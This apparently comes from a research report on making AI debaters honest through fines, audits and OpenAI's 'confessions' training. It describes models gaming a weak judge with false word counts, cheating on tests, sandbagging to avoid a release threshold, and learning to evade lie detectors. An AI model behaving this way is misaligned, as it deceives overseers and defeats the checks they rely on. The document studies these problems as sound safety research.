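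Penalties for lying might help when a claim is easier to check than the answer. For example, an auditor can find out whether a contract contains a particular clause without knowing whether the company should sign it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, skill at persuading the judge carried over easily to new problems, so a debater that learned to stop bluffing on audited questions might also stop on others, though nobody has shown that it would.

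Penalties for lying could also teach a debater to evade detection instead of being honest. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training a model with an imperfect lie detector can have this effect. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, they trained a detector on reliable labels for 5% of their examples and used it to label the rest.

Expert audits may be harder to fool than an automatic detector, but they have a similar weakness. They probably catch the fewest lies on the hardest questions, where people most need the debate. A debater that can recognise those questions could lie only on them.

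### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tested a way to encourage models to admit dishonesty without penalizing them. After answering a request, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have done and whether it succeeded. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the confession is graded only on honesty during training, and its contents never count against the model. A model that admits to cheating on a test gets a higher reward for the confession and keeps whatever reward it earned by cheating.

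Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats in its answer might be honest about it afterwards. Suppose that on a hard programming task, an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and cheating has a 50% chance, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. Even if a false denial would fool the confession's judge half of the time, admitting the cheating has a higher expected reward as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half of the time.

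One experiment used the same weak judge to grade answers and confessions. The tasks included writing a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge often accepted the false count. During training, the judge got worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

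eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that across several tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess about 4.4% of the time on average. That is encouraging, but a model that rarely misbehaved would also get a low figure, even if it seldom confessed. In some tests of cheating, the model reported nearly 90% of its violations. eWeek also notes that OpenAI called the work a proof of concept and that the experiments were fairly small.

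Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. The model became more likely to clearly admit misbehavior, but its confessions got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. It often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to stay below a score that would have prevented its release. Models were also less likely to confess when they had misunderstood a task than when they had cheated deliberately.

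In AI debate, researchers could ask each debater after the verdict to list any false claims it had made. This would not deter lying, because a debater would keep any reward its lies had gained. It might even encourage lying if admissions were easier to verify than denials. Suppose a debater earns 0.1 when a judge accepts its confession, and the judge accepts 95% of true admissions but only 85% of honest statements that there is nothing to confess. A debater that lies and admits it would then earn 0.01 more from its confession, on average, than one that truthfully reports no lies. Designers could avoid this by using the confession's reward to train only the confession.

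Designers could not use confessions to decide whom to fine, because debaters would learn to deny everything. Perjury law has the same problem with witnesses who want to take back a lie. But confessions could help researchers measure how well an audit works. If debaters confessed to 100 lies and auditors who hadn't seen the confessions had caught 50 of them, the auditors would be catching roughly half, at least of the kinds of lie that debaters admit. The designers could then adjust the fine for every debate without punishing anyone for confessing.

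Barak and colleagues warn that a model might confess honestly when asked about something but leave out what people didn't think to ask about. A debater that misled the judge with true statements could accurately report that it had said nothing false.

### A trial of fines in debate training

No published experiment has yet tested fines for false statements in AI debate training, as far as the work described here goes, but one could build on Kenton and colleagues' set-up. Their maths problems have known answers, so researchers could measure the results precisely while giving the training program only what an audit would reveal. They could compare four kinds of training:

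- the judge's verdict alone
- the verdict and automatic checks of every quotation and sum, with a deduction for each false one
- the verdict and audits of a random 5% of debates, with a fine for each false claim
- the verdict and the same number of audits, with the auditors' time spent on finding the right answers to reward the solver

Critics would be free to concede in all four versions. The researchers should run each version at least five times, because Kenton and colleagues' three or four runs per method left small differences uncertain. They should also leave some types of problem out of the audits and count lies with a method not used in training. Detecting a fall in false claims from 10% to 7% would take about 1,350 claims from each version, and more if claims from the same run tend to be similar.

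The comparison between the last two versions matters most, because it tests whether auditors' time is better spent imposing fines than providing right answers. To succeed, fines would have to reduce false claims on the types of problem that nobody audited, while critics still found as many real mistakes as before. Otherwise the debaters might only have learned to avoid false claims where auditors look, or to say less.

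Maths is a favourable place to test fines because auditors can settle almost any dispute. Fines that failed there would be unlikely to work on legal or political questions, where even experts disagree about what counts as false. If fines did work in maths, researchers would still need to repeat the trial with auditors who often make mistakes.
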